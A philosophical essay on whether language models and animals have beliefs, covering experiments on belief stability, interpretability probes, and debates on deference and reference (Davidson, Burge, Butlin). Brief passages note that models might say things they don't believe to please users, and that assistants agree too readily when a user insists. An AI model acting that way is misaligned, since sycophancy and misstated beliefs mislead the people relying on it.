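Goldstein and Levinstein argued in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models represent the world, but they found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act. Some results suggested that they do. In bargaining games, GPT-3 made higher offers after playing the side that receives them, and GPT-4 asked for a smaller share after playing the side that makes them. Coding agents now make long plans and revise them when something fails, but users set their goals, and each session usually starts afresh. Goldstein and Levinstein thought the most serious objection to models having beliefs was that a slight change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggested that each session might be a separate agent, or that models might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things they don't believe to achieve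 it. Above all, they wanted researchers to measure how stable behaviour is across prompts.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment does this for one kind of decision, and the threat now looks much smaller for capable models. Turning a threshold into a bet changes the prompt, but the strongest models barely respond to the new wording. The results are weaker evidence about desire, because the prompts state the penalty for each mistake and a model can do well by following instructions, without wanting anything. On Stalnaker's view, belief and desire come as a pair, and whether these models have desires is still in doubt. The experiment also tests only single choices, so it doesn't show that one belief guides a coding agent through a hundred steps.

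### Only as if?

A simple hospital program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease and compare it with a threshold. The program would do extremely well on the kidney part of the test, since one number would determine all its outputs, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient. Perhaps a language model also behaves only as if it had beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still say this.

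An interpretationist can reply that having a belief is just fitting such a pattern well enough. The hospital's program fits a very narrow pattern, whereas the same language model can also play Werewolf and forecast experiments. The reply is reasonable, but it won't satisfy a representationalist, who wants to know whether something inside the model encodes the degree of belief and causes the decisions.

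*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal evidence of this kind. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with the option of not answering. In Gemma 3 27B, they measured the difference in internal activity between questions where the model was confident and questions where it was less confident. Adding this difference to the model's activity on other questions made it decline to answer less often, and subtracting it made the model decline more often. This shows that an internal state affected the decision, which prediction alone can't show. But the researchers chose the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option of not answering, so the pattern they found could partly be a readiness to answer. They also showed an effect on only one kind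 of decision. For a belief about a patient, a better test would alter one internal state and check whether all 16 outputs changed together.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small maze described in text, collecting a key to open a door. Before the model began reasoning, probes of its internal activity could tell with 100 per cent accuracy whether it had the key. Yet the model sometimes chose bad moves, and in three examples it walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. Editing its internal activity gave only limited control over its next move, while replacing its reasoning with reasoning from another decision had a much stronger effect.

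### Model, conversation or persona

If a belief depends on reasoning that a model wrote in one conversation, the belief may not belong to the model as a whole. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for what holds it. The model is the set of weights that serves every user. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread, which Chalmers favours, is the whole conversation, even if the company switches to another model halfway through. A persona is a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that the model can adopt in many conversations.

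Beckmann and Butlin argue for the virtual instance over the thread. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it influenced each word up to the rhyme. A different model that took over mid-line would have the words but not the plan, and might end with "habit" instead. They think such a conversation contains two successive minds. Birch, whom they discuss, doubts that even a single model's steps are connected closely enough to make one mind, because he thinks little besides the transcript links them. The rhyme is a good reply to him, because the representation of "rabbit" influenced the line before the word appeared in the transcript.

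They also consider the role of personas. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it adopt a broadly malicious character, and they cite evidence that the model's internal marking of claims as true or false varies with the persona. If it does, the assistant and the malicious character could have different beliefs although they share the same weights. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) treats a character stored in the weights as only a potential mind, which becomes an actual one when a conversation brings out its dispositions.

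Smolin and Wilder measured part of this. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation among answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Suppose five pieces of reasoning about one patient led to average answers of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. These averages have a variance of 50. If the five answers that followed each piece of reasoning also had a variance of 50 around their average, the reasoning would account for exactly half of the variation.

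The researchers also inferred z from responses that followed one piece of reasoning and used it to predict responses that followed another. The predictions usually kept some of their accuracy, but were generally more accurate when both sets of responses followed the same reasoning. This weakens the comparison with the hospital's program, because z can't merely stand for the patient's age and weight if it changes while the patient stays the same. It may still stand for something in the written reasoning, which the model uses in later answers much as Otto uses his notebook.

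The best attribution therefore depends on the belief. If a model gives nearly the same answer in every conversation, as it presumably does about the capital of France, we can reasonably attribute the belief to the model. A suspicion that Jamie is a werewolf, which the model forms while thinking about one game, belongs to the instance that did the thinking. Smolin and Wilder didn't switch models mid-conversation, so their experiment can't distinguish between instances and threads. They didn't vary the persona either, but researchers could use their method to do so. They could present the same 500 patients to the assistant and to the malicious character, and check whether each character's stated probabilities predicted its own decisions better than the other character's decisions.

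## Dogs and chimpanzees: belief without language

Smolin and Wilder could compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions, but with animals we have only behaviour to go on. In a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It stands on its hind legs at the oak, paws at the trunk and barks up into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

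Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), argues that only creatures with a language have beliefs, so dogs have none. He accepts that talk of beliefs helps us predict what dogs do, and that we often have no better explanation of their behavior, but he argues that a useful explanation can still be false. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might find it just as helpful to suppose that a missile wanted to destroy a plane, though Davidson grants that dogs are much more like us than missiles are.

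### Davidson's argument

The oak is the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. A person could believe one of these things and not the others, but it is hard to see what would show which of them a dog believes. We might say only that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat is up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. He doubts that a dog can think of something as a tree unless it has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular one of these beliefs is required, but a creature can't have a belief about a tree if it has none of them.

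Davidson admits that this doesn't prove that belief requires language. His full argument adds two steps:

1. A belief gets its content from its place in a network of other beliefs, most of them true.
2. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have a language.
4. So a creature without a language has no beliefs.

Davidson supports the second step with an example about surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he must stop believing the coin is there and also notice that what he believed differs from what he found, which involves a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be able to be surprised in this way.

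The third step depends on the idea that a belief can be true or false regardless of what the believer thinks. Davidson compares a creature on its own to someone fixed to one spot, who can tell an object's direction but not its distance, because measuring distance requires a second viewpoint. He suggests that creatures similarly get the idea of an objective world by communicating with each other about the same things. He concedes that he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way to get it.

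Malcolm would have accepted part of this. He held that a dog can think that the cat is up the oak, but that only a language user can "have the thought" that it is, because having the thought requires being aware of one's own awareness. Davidson's argument implies that no creature can think something without also being able to have the thought in Malcolm's sense.

### Which step is false?

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, rejects either the second step or the third, depending on what "the concept of belief" means. On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it understands that others can represent the world wrongly. Psychologists test children for this by asking where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Most researchers think children don't pass until about age four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is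 under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs, so on this reading the second step is false.

Some psychologists think that infants pass versions of the test that don't use words. Chimpanzees may pass them too. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees look in advance at the place where someone falsely believes an object to be, even though they know it is gone. If this shows that they have the concept of belief, then the third step is false.

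On a less demanding reading, having the concept requires only a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson treats surprise as the sign of this grasp. He discusses Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a dog-like visitor from another planet. Arthur fails to hammer a piece of metal into shape, sits staring for fifteen minutes, then jumps up and builds a bigger fire. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs, but Davidson's argument implies that a creature without a language is never surprised in this sense.

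Roskies points out that human infants seem to be surprised well before they can talk. Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. The infants looked longer when the screen came down to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. Davidson could answer that a longer look isn't surprise in his sense, because an infant might register the mismatch without having a belief about its earlier belief. This is a fair answer, but it makes his second step harder to accept, because if surprise requires a thought about one's own beliefs, it is no longer obvious that every believer must be capable of surprise.

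Roskies also doubts that getting a second viewpoint requires speech. Two animals that hunt or search together respond to the same object and to each other.

### Stating what a dog believes

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, raises a different difficulty, that of saying what a dog believes. He thinks that dogs have states that work very much like beliefs, since they come from perception and inference and combine with desires to produce action. He adds that it would be remarkable if a theory without beliefs could explain what dogs do but not what people do.

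In Stich's example, Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, and later digs at that spot. It seems natural to say Fido believes there is a bone there, but he has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale, and he would happily chew a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya. We wouldn't say that a person this ignorant about bones had beliefs about them. The same goes for Malcolm's dog, which knows very little of what we know about trees and cats.

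David Armstrong thought this was just a gap in our knowledge. In his view, when we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we use our own concepts to pick out the things the dog's concepts pick out. Animal psychologists might eventually discover what the dog's concepts are, though it could take generations. Stich replies that even a complete account would not help. Suppose psychologists listed every combination of shape, texture and chemistry that makes Fido respond to something as a bone. We still couldn't say that Fido believes there is an object with those properties in front of him, because only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

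For Stich, this follows from how people attribute beliefs. We can state what someone believes only if they share much of our own network of beliefs on the subject, whereas Davidson requires the network to be mostly true. Unlike Davidson, Stich doesn't conclude that a creature that fails his requirement, because its beliefs are too unlike ours, has no beliefs. If he did, he would also have to say that a scientist of the distant future, explaining a theory we couldn't understand, believed none of it.

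But beliefs that nobody can state are also strange. Stich says we have no obvious way to call them true or false, since we normally call a belief true if the sentence that states it is true. He concludes that animals fit the ordinary concept of belief in some ways but not others, so the concept doesn't settle whether they have beliefs.

Malcolm's story makes it hard to accept that the dog's state is neither true nor false, because the dog is barking up the wrong tree. Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, nevertheless holds that the most basic beliefs, in people as well as animals, don't represent situations in a way that can be true or false. His view rules out what seems to be the best explanation of why the dog went to the wrong place, which is that it had a false belief.

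### Less exact contents

One reply to Stich is that a belief's content can be less exact than any sentence we would use to report it. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* defends animal beliefs this way, using Stalnaker's account of content among others, though it prefers one by Jon Barwise and John Perry. For Stalnaker, a belief divides the possibilities into those it rules out and those it leaves open. Malcolm's dog treats the cat as above it in this tree, not in the next one or behind the fence, but has no view on whether the tree is an oak or the oldest in sight. Its belief rules out the actual situation, so the belief is false, even if no English sentence captures it exactly.

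Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, add that our reports of other people's beliefs are often inexact too. In an example they borrow from Schwitzgebel, Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Her report explains the tears even if Davy doesn't know his teacher's name. No two people have exactly the same network of beliefs, so if reports required a perfect match, nobody could report anyone else's beliefs. Stich could answer that he only requires the networks to be similar enough, but then he needs to say how similar, and Starzak and Newen think that depends on what we are trying to explain.

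Starzak and Newen also think that we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what they are, by testing how flexibly it uses information. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, and anyone who knows that an ant has detected the smell can predict what it will do. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away from its nest. It can learn which people are harmless, but when protecting its nest it has only one response to anything it counts as a predator. Vervet monkeys have a separate escape response for eagles, snakes and leopards, but they use what they know about each other's social relations in many ways. The more uses an animal has for a piece of information, the more belief-like Starzak and Newen consider that information. Evans used the same idea to distinguish a man's belief that a food is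 poisonous from a rat's aversion to it.

Other experiments suggest that rats can do better than the one in Evans's example. In a maze with eight arms, they can learn that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen say that such a rat has a basic belief, because it combines information about food, place and time, and can quickly learn a new combination. This standard is low, and in a note they apply it even to honeybees. They accept this because they think states can be more or less like beliefs, so a bee's can be slightly belief-like and a rat's much more so. This also answers Davidson's first step, because although beliefs may well come in networks, no sharp line separates a network that is rich enough from one that is too poor.

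### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Starzak and Newen also require a believer to adjust its beliefs in response to new evidence. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested this in five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue pointing to one box, and let it choose. The chimpanzee then got a clue pointing to the other box and chose again. In the first experiment, one clue was strong (the chimpanzee saw the food) and the other was weak (it heard something rattle when the experimenter shook the box).

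A chimpanzee that weighs evidence should change its choice if the weak clue comes first and keep it if the strong clue comes first. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that the groups had 15 to 23 animals, and that rational choices were two or three times as common as other choices in every experiment. The table gives further figures from *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract that seems to cover three of the five experiments and adds a new one about competitors.

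| Experiment | Chimpanzees | When they switched more often | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting clues, first version | 15 | When the first clue was the weaker one | χ² = 14.03, p < 0.001 |
| Conflicting clues, second version | 15 | When the first clue was the weaker one | χ² = 20.52, p < 0.001 |
| Undermined clues | 22 | When the experimenter undermined the first clue | χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001 |
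| Disagreement with a competitor | 22 | When only the competitor had evidence | z = 2.02, p = 0.043 |

A p below 0.001 means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times.

The first two results rule out the possibility that the chimpanzees always followed the latest clue or always stuck to their first choice, since either habit would make them behave the same way whichever clue came first. Schleihauf and colleagues also say that the animals did not give each type of evidence a fixed value, as they would if they simply preferred, for example, sights to sounds. The chimpanzees were probably not just counting clues either, because their choices were again mostly rational when the team compared new evidence with redundant evidence.

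In the experiment with undermined clues, the chimpanzee first chose a box because it had seen what looked like food through blurry glass or heard a rattle. The experimenter then revealed the source of the clue, which was a picture of an apple glued to a screen in the visual version and a stone in the sound version. In comparison trials, the experimenter instead revealed a plain transparent screen or a leaf, neither of which explained the clue away. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after seeing the picture or the stone, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two versions.

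The best explanation is that the chimpanzees connected the object with the earlier clue and stopped relying on that clue. They weren't simply following a clue to the other box, because the experimenter gave no new evidence for it. They also weren't switching whenever someone revealed something, since that happened in both conditions. A stone might put a chimpanzee off more than an edible leaf, but this wouldn't explain the visual version, where a picture of food should if anything have made the box more attractive.

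The researchers draw a stronger conclusion. ScienceAlert quotes Schleihauf as saying that reflective responsiveness to reasons means being aware of why one holds certain beliefs. The experiment doesn't require this conclusion, because a chimpanzee could reason that the noise came from a stone and so is no sign of food, which is a thought about the box rather than about its own beliefs.

Two other studies offer more direct evidence that apes recognise that they could be wrong. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose between two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted it more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues used lenses to make a reward look larger or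 smaller from a second angle. When the two views conflicted, apes and five-year-olds looked into the boxes again before making a final choice. Low confidence could explain both results without any thought about belief. If it does, Davidson can deny that these apes have the concept of belief, but it becomes harder to see why they would need that concept to have beliefs.

Other animals may do worse. *Nonverbal Rationality?* tested dogs, pigs and two-year-old children with a reliable human informant, who always indicated where the reward was, and an unreliable one, who was right only half the time. All three groups responded unselectively to the unreliability, though to different degrees. This is only weak evidence that dogs lack beliefs, since the two-year-olds also responded unselectively.

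### Access and endorsement without deference

Animals can meet the accessibility condition without being able to report their beliefs, because accessibility also covers the use of information in action. Malcolm's dog uses its information about the cat to decide where to run and which branches to bark at. It would be a better candidate for belief if it could also use that information to wait behind the oak or to lead another dog there.

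The chimpanzees also show that endorsement doesn't require language. They accept a clue when they choose a box, and many stop accepting it when they learn where it came from. This looks like a simple form of considered endorsement. The control conditions support this, because a check that reveals nothing wrong has less effect on the choice.

An animal has no language community to defer to. Chimpanzees may sometimes rely on each other about where food is. In the experiment with competitors, they changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. But these conditions also differ in whether the chimpanzee itself had evidence, and a chimpanzee that was merely guessing might switch more readily whatever its competitor knew. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a second experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, in which chimpanzees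 disregarded a partner that pointed to the other box, whereas children tended to look again. Even a chimpanzee that did follow its partner would be relying on it only for a fact about the box, not to settle what counts as food.

If Malcolm's dog or these chimpanzees have beliefs, then deference can't be necessary for belief in general, though it may still be necessary for beliefs with some contents. Most people couldn't tell a good fake bone from a real one either, but they can have beliefs about bones by deferring to experts, as they do with elms. The dog has only its own ability to tell things apart, so it can be wrong about where the cat is, but it probably can't be wrong about whether the tree is an oak.

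## The arthritis patient and the chatbot: using words one half understands

Someone who points at an elm and calls it a beech has said something false, even if they can't tell the two trees apart. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam wrote that his own concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches. He explained that speakers divide the labour of language. A few people can tell elms from beeches, and the rest of us rely on them when we use the words. A dog has nobody to rely on in this way, but a language model might, because it learned its words from us.

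### The patient and his doctor

Putnam knew too little about elms, but he believed nothing false about them. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagined a man who is plainly mistaken about arthritis. The man has had it for years and believes, correctly, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. One day he tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

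Burge's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Before the doctor corrects him, the patient falsely believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. His life could have gone the same way in every physical detail while the people around him used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that case he would have had no beliefs about arthritis, because no word he knew would have meant arthritis.
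4. So what he believes depends partly on how his community uses words.

The first step, that the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis, needs the most defence. If he had a concept of his own that covered aches in both joints and thighs, his fear would have been true, and the doctor would have had no reason to contradict him. When corrected, he gives up his view, like anyone who has been wrong about a disease, and doesn't react as if he and the doctor had been using one word for two things. The correction doesn't give him the concept. Burge says the argument would be the same if the patient had died right after voicing his fear.

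McKinsey agrees that both descriptions of the patient seem right, but questions whether they show that the contents of his beliefs depend on his community. One reason for doubt is that we often report beliefs loosely, as Davy's mother did when she said what he thought of Ms Sanchez. Perhaps "he thinks he has arthritis in his thigh" is only the most convenient description of a thought that has no exact name. If so, the same is true of his belief that he has arthritis in his wrists, which any doctor would take literally. Most of us know no more about most of the diseases we can name than the patient knows about arthritis, so this reply would imply that we have very few beliefs about diseases.

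### Borrowing a word, accepting correction, trusting an expert

When philosophers say that the patient "defers" to doctors, they may mean that he lets medical experts settle what "arthritis" applies to, that he is disposed to accept correction when he misuses the word, or that he believes what his doctor tells him about his leg.

Sharing the experts' concept, accepting their corrections and believing what they believe often go together, but they don't have to. An atheist can use "transubstantiation" to mean what Catholic theologians mean by it, and let them correct her on points of doctrine, without believing that it ever happens. A more stubborn patient than Burge's might insist that his doctor is wrong and that arthritis does occur in thighs. We would naturally say that he was mistaken about arthritis, so he still seems to have the doctor's concept although he refuses the correction. A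 speaker can also accept correction without having shared the concept, as with "boot", which Hattiangadi and Schoubye use to show how English varies. A British visitor to Toronto says that her suitcase is in the boot. When Canadians explain that boots go on feet, she switches to "trunk", but she never meant footwear by "boot".

Social externalists need only the assumption that a speaker lets others settle what a word applies to. Burge thinks that someone who partly understands a term has the standard concept because they are willing to defer, a claim that *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* (2012) disputes. The case of the stubborn patient suggests that willingness to accept correction, at least, is not essential. It may be enough that he learned the word from other speakers and goes on using it as a word of their language.

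Borrowing a word from an expert and trusting the expert's opinion can lead to conflicting beliefs about the same leg. Clark and Chalmers allow that if a patient always defers to his doctor, her opinions might count among his beliefs, like the entries in Otto's notebook. Burge's doctor thinks the trouble in the thigh is some other disease, so the patient would tend to have a true belief that he has another disease there, rather than the false belief Burge gives him, that he has arthritis there. Clark and Chalmers add that the result might match Burge's if the patient used medical experts only as "terminological consultants".

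Burge's description fits his own story better. The patient is worried about arthritis before he asks the doctor about his thigh, so the doctor's opinion can't yet have guided the patient's actions.

### What the grocer knows

If other people hold the information that settles what a belief is about, the belief may seem to fail the accessibility condition. O'Madagain's *Outsourcing Concepts* presents this as a conflict between deference and usefulness. Suppose a man with arthritis hears from a neighbour that artichokes cure it. A belief should help turn his desire for a cure into action by leading him to get some artichokes, but he has only a vague idea of what they are.

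The standard answer is that he believes arthritis can be cured by whatever his neighbour means by "artichokes". O'Madagain thinks this wrongly makes the belief about words. Burge had already pointed out that people in this position may deny having thought about labels at all. Small children can believe that the stove runs on gas without having the concept of meaning. An expert can also consider the same thought as the person who defers to her, and it would be absurd if she had to think of artichokes as whatever she herself means by the word.

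The standard answer also counts too many cases as belief. Suppose the neighbour, a reliable Uzbek speaker, says "Artrit artishok bilan davolash mumkin", which means that arthritis can be cured with artichokes. A listener who knows no Uzbek can believe that whatever she said is true, but that belief won't lead him to try artichokes for his arthritis.

O'Madagain would rather treat the grocer's knowledge as Clark and Chalmers treat Otto's notebook. To set off for the shop, the man only has to remember that artichokes are some kind of vegetable. He doesn't need to recognise one until he gets there, and the grocer can do that for him. Even people who know what artichokes look like don't need to picture one when they set off, just as nobody needs to see a horse to think about horses.

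The notebook conditions therefore restrict the knowledge behind our concepts much less than they restrict our beliefs. Anyone who defers on a word already accepts the expert's use of it. It makes little sense to ask whether a child once consciously endorsed that "red" picks out red things. And a delay in reaching the expert doesn't matter, as long as the belief can prompt the person to act in the meantime.

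Using words they half understand allows people to know more than they could by dividing facts among themselves. In O'Madagain's example, Delilah, a doctor, and Harriet, a horticulturalist, want to memorise an encyclopaedia of herbal remedies. Each entry involves one medical concept and one plant concept. Suppose each woman has room for 1,000 concepts, and an entry takes up as much room as the concepts she has to store for it.

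| Method | Entries each woman stores | Different entries stored by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both start at A and store both concepts | 500 | 500 |
| They start at opposite ends and store both concepts | 500 | 1,000 |
| They start at opposite ends and leave one concept in each entry to the other | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Two men who memorise a phone book from opposite ends get only the benefit in the second row. As a pair they store twice as many numbers, but neither knows the numbers the other has learned. O'Madagain argues that Delilah, by contrast, knows all 1,000 of her entries, even though Harriet is the one who knows which plants they are about. Doctors do something similar when they prescribe drugs that only a pharmacist could identify.

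O'Madagain explains well why delay is harmless, but not what is wrong with the belief acquired from the Uzbek neighbour. A phone can now translate her sentence in seconds, much faster than a trip to the grocer, yet we still wouldn't say that the listener believed artichokes cure arthritis before he translated it. The man who heard it in English already has a thought he can use. He knows that the cure is a vegetable and that a grocer will probably sell it. Delilah can pass the same test if she knows that the unfamiliar words name plants and that Harriet can find them. So a belief must still be accessible to the person who holds it, but only someone else needs to know the details that settle what it is about.

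### Concepts held by a machine

If a grocer can store the knowledge behind someone's concept, perhaps an AI system can too. Cappelen and Dever (2021) explore this idea in the closing chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, having argued earlier in the book that AI systems can have concepts. If they are right, and if a device can be part of a person's mind, then people inherit the conceptual abilities of any AI system that is part of their minds. Cappelen and Dever also point out a less radical option. Putnam and Burge leave it to experts to settle what some words mean, and artificial experts could do this as well as human ones.

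Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, which prevents her from getting a mortgage. Suppose a loan officer begins to call applicants "high risk" exactly when SmartCredit classifies them that way, though nobody can say what these applicants have in common. On the less radical view, the program determines which people the officer's phrase applies to. On the more radical view, the officer also has the program's grasp of the category, because the program is part of the officer's mind.

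Cappelen and Dever suggest that human experts might belong to a person's mind in the same way, at least for determining which concepts the person has. The experts would have to be easy to consult, and the person would have to defer to them. They extend the idea even to the chain of speakers who passed a name down to us, because our connection to it is constant, easy and automatic. Meanings, which Putnam placed outside the head, would then still be part of the mind. Cappelen and Dever offer this as a conjecture, and stress how loosely Clark and Chalmers stated their conditions.

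This view extends the mind so far that anyone who can name Aristotle would have medieval copyists as part of their mind. We also don't need it to explain what the loan officer means, since Putnam could talk about elms without a botanist being part of his mind. If someone disconnected SmartCredit, she would still understand loans as well as before, but she would not know whom to call high risk. It seems more accurate to say that she borrows the category than that she has mastered it.

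Even borrowing a word's meaning from an expert has a risk when the expert is a machine. In the same chapter, Cappelen and Dever describe programs that revise their own goals, so that nobody knows which property they are detecting. If a loan officer deferred to such a program, her own words might begin to apply to different people without her noticing.

### A chatbot that has never had a headache

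Machines can also defer to people. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that such deference can give our concepts to chatbots but not to pure language models. His example is a medical chatbot that asks users about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Mandelkern and Linzen mention his position among earlier views in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023).

Butlin thinks that what a system represents depends on what it is for. The medical chatbot succeeds only if it gets the user's condition right, so it needs to represent rashes and headaches. The function of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to continue a text in a likely way, which requires only information about words. It might correctly output that Richard I was king of England before John. Butlin would explain this by saying that GPT-3 has the information that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. People can use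 GPT-3 to look up facts about kings, but he counts only the purposes that guided its makers.

A chatbot must also be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent red skin and a green plant, for example, it must be able to represent green skin too. Once it can do this, social externalism applies. Suppose the chatbot knows a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and calls a stain from a marker pen a tattoo. The user corrects it, and it changes how it uses the word. Butlin takes this as a reason to say it has our concept of a tattoo.

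He argues that other accounts of how people share concepts give the same result. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call may still keep track of curlews by listening to a friend who can. Similarly, a chatbot can keep track of headaches by relying on users who say they have one.

The arthritis patient has the condition but only half understands the word, whereas a chatbot may have excellent textbook knowledge of headaches but has never had one. Butlin replies that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English, and that a man born without legs can understand a report that someone kicked the winning penalty. Butlin accepts that a chatbot is a more extreme case, because these people had other senses and other experiences of their bodies. But it is hard to say how much experience someone needs to think about kicking, and social externalists have no reason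 to set the standard high.

Butlin's division doesn't suit today's systems very well. Most people now use fine-tuned assistants, and developers train coding agents partly by rewarding them when their programs pass tests. By Butlin's standard, most of these systems belong with his chatbots, because the purposes that shaped them concern programs, illnesses and train times as well as words.

But the chatbot is the same network as the language model it was fine-tuned from, and it learned most of what it knows before fine-tuning. It is hard to believe that its state for "rash" was only about a word before fine-tuning and was about rashes a week later, when fine-tuning had barely changed it. The Othello network's task was also to predict, in its case moves, and it came to represent the board because the position determines which moves are legal. What people write about rashes also depends on rashes,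 though much less strictly. A system's purpose is therefore useful evidence of what it represents, but it probably doesn't sharply separate chatbots from language models.

Today's assistants also differ from Burge's patient in how they accept correction. The patient presumably remembers being corrected. After the remark about the marker pen, an assistant will normally use "tattoo" properly for the rest of the conversation, but the next user may have to make the same correction. Assistants can also agree too readily. Butlin's criterion is that a system should follow the way experts use a word, but a model that would agree that arthritis occurs in thighs if a user insisted for long enough follows the user instead.

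### Luke, the ants and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen think that even a pure language model's words may refer to things in the world. They imagine a picnic at which ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

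Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He has read one article, which consisted of a single false sentence. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel, whom they fit. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, he refers to Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, and he doesn't need to know this history.

Suppose a language model is trained on the same article and writes the same false sentence. Sceptics say the model can't refer to Peano because it has only received strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings, unlike the ants' trail, have a history of use that connects them to Peano. Like Luke, the model has no access to that history.

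They leave open whether a model belongs to the community whose history it draws on, so they don't claim to have proved that its words refer. They imagine a man called Izzy who has been alone in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with only a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks isolation rules out reference, but it is less help in deciding whether a model belongs to the community, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out.

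*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Koch's related argument that a model's texts inherit reference from its training data, at least for proper names and certain other basic terms. It adds that an account of reference should also explain how vectors, the long lists of numbers a model computes with, can be about anything outside language, which Koch's argument does not do.

### Which bat?

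Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that history is enough. They rely on a remark by Saul Kripke, a founder of the externalist tradition, that to borrow a name from other people, one must intend to use it for the same thing as they do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to their pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when they call the aardvark. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premises are that meaning always requires intentions or similar attitudes, and that language models don't have the right ones.

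They support the first premise with an example. Sita sees a shape in the window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners think she means a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

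This shows that a speaker's intention can determine which of a word's two existing meanings applies, but not that a word has no meaning unless the speaker intends one. In another of their examples, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing which kind of bat, and later reports that someone said so. Her report has a definite content, even though she couldn't say what it is, because the first speaker's intention determines that content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, since Sita is deferring, but they think such cases are rare.

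They also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, although a photocopier has no intentions. In their view, the copy keeps the meaning that Carson gave the original. So words can pass through a machine and still mean something, if the process preserves their meaning. A language model writes new sentences, which have no author's intention behind them as the copy has Carson's. But Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is about words, and a model's words aren't new. At most, the first premise requires something to settle which of our words the model is using when it writes "bat".

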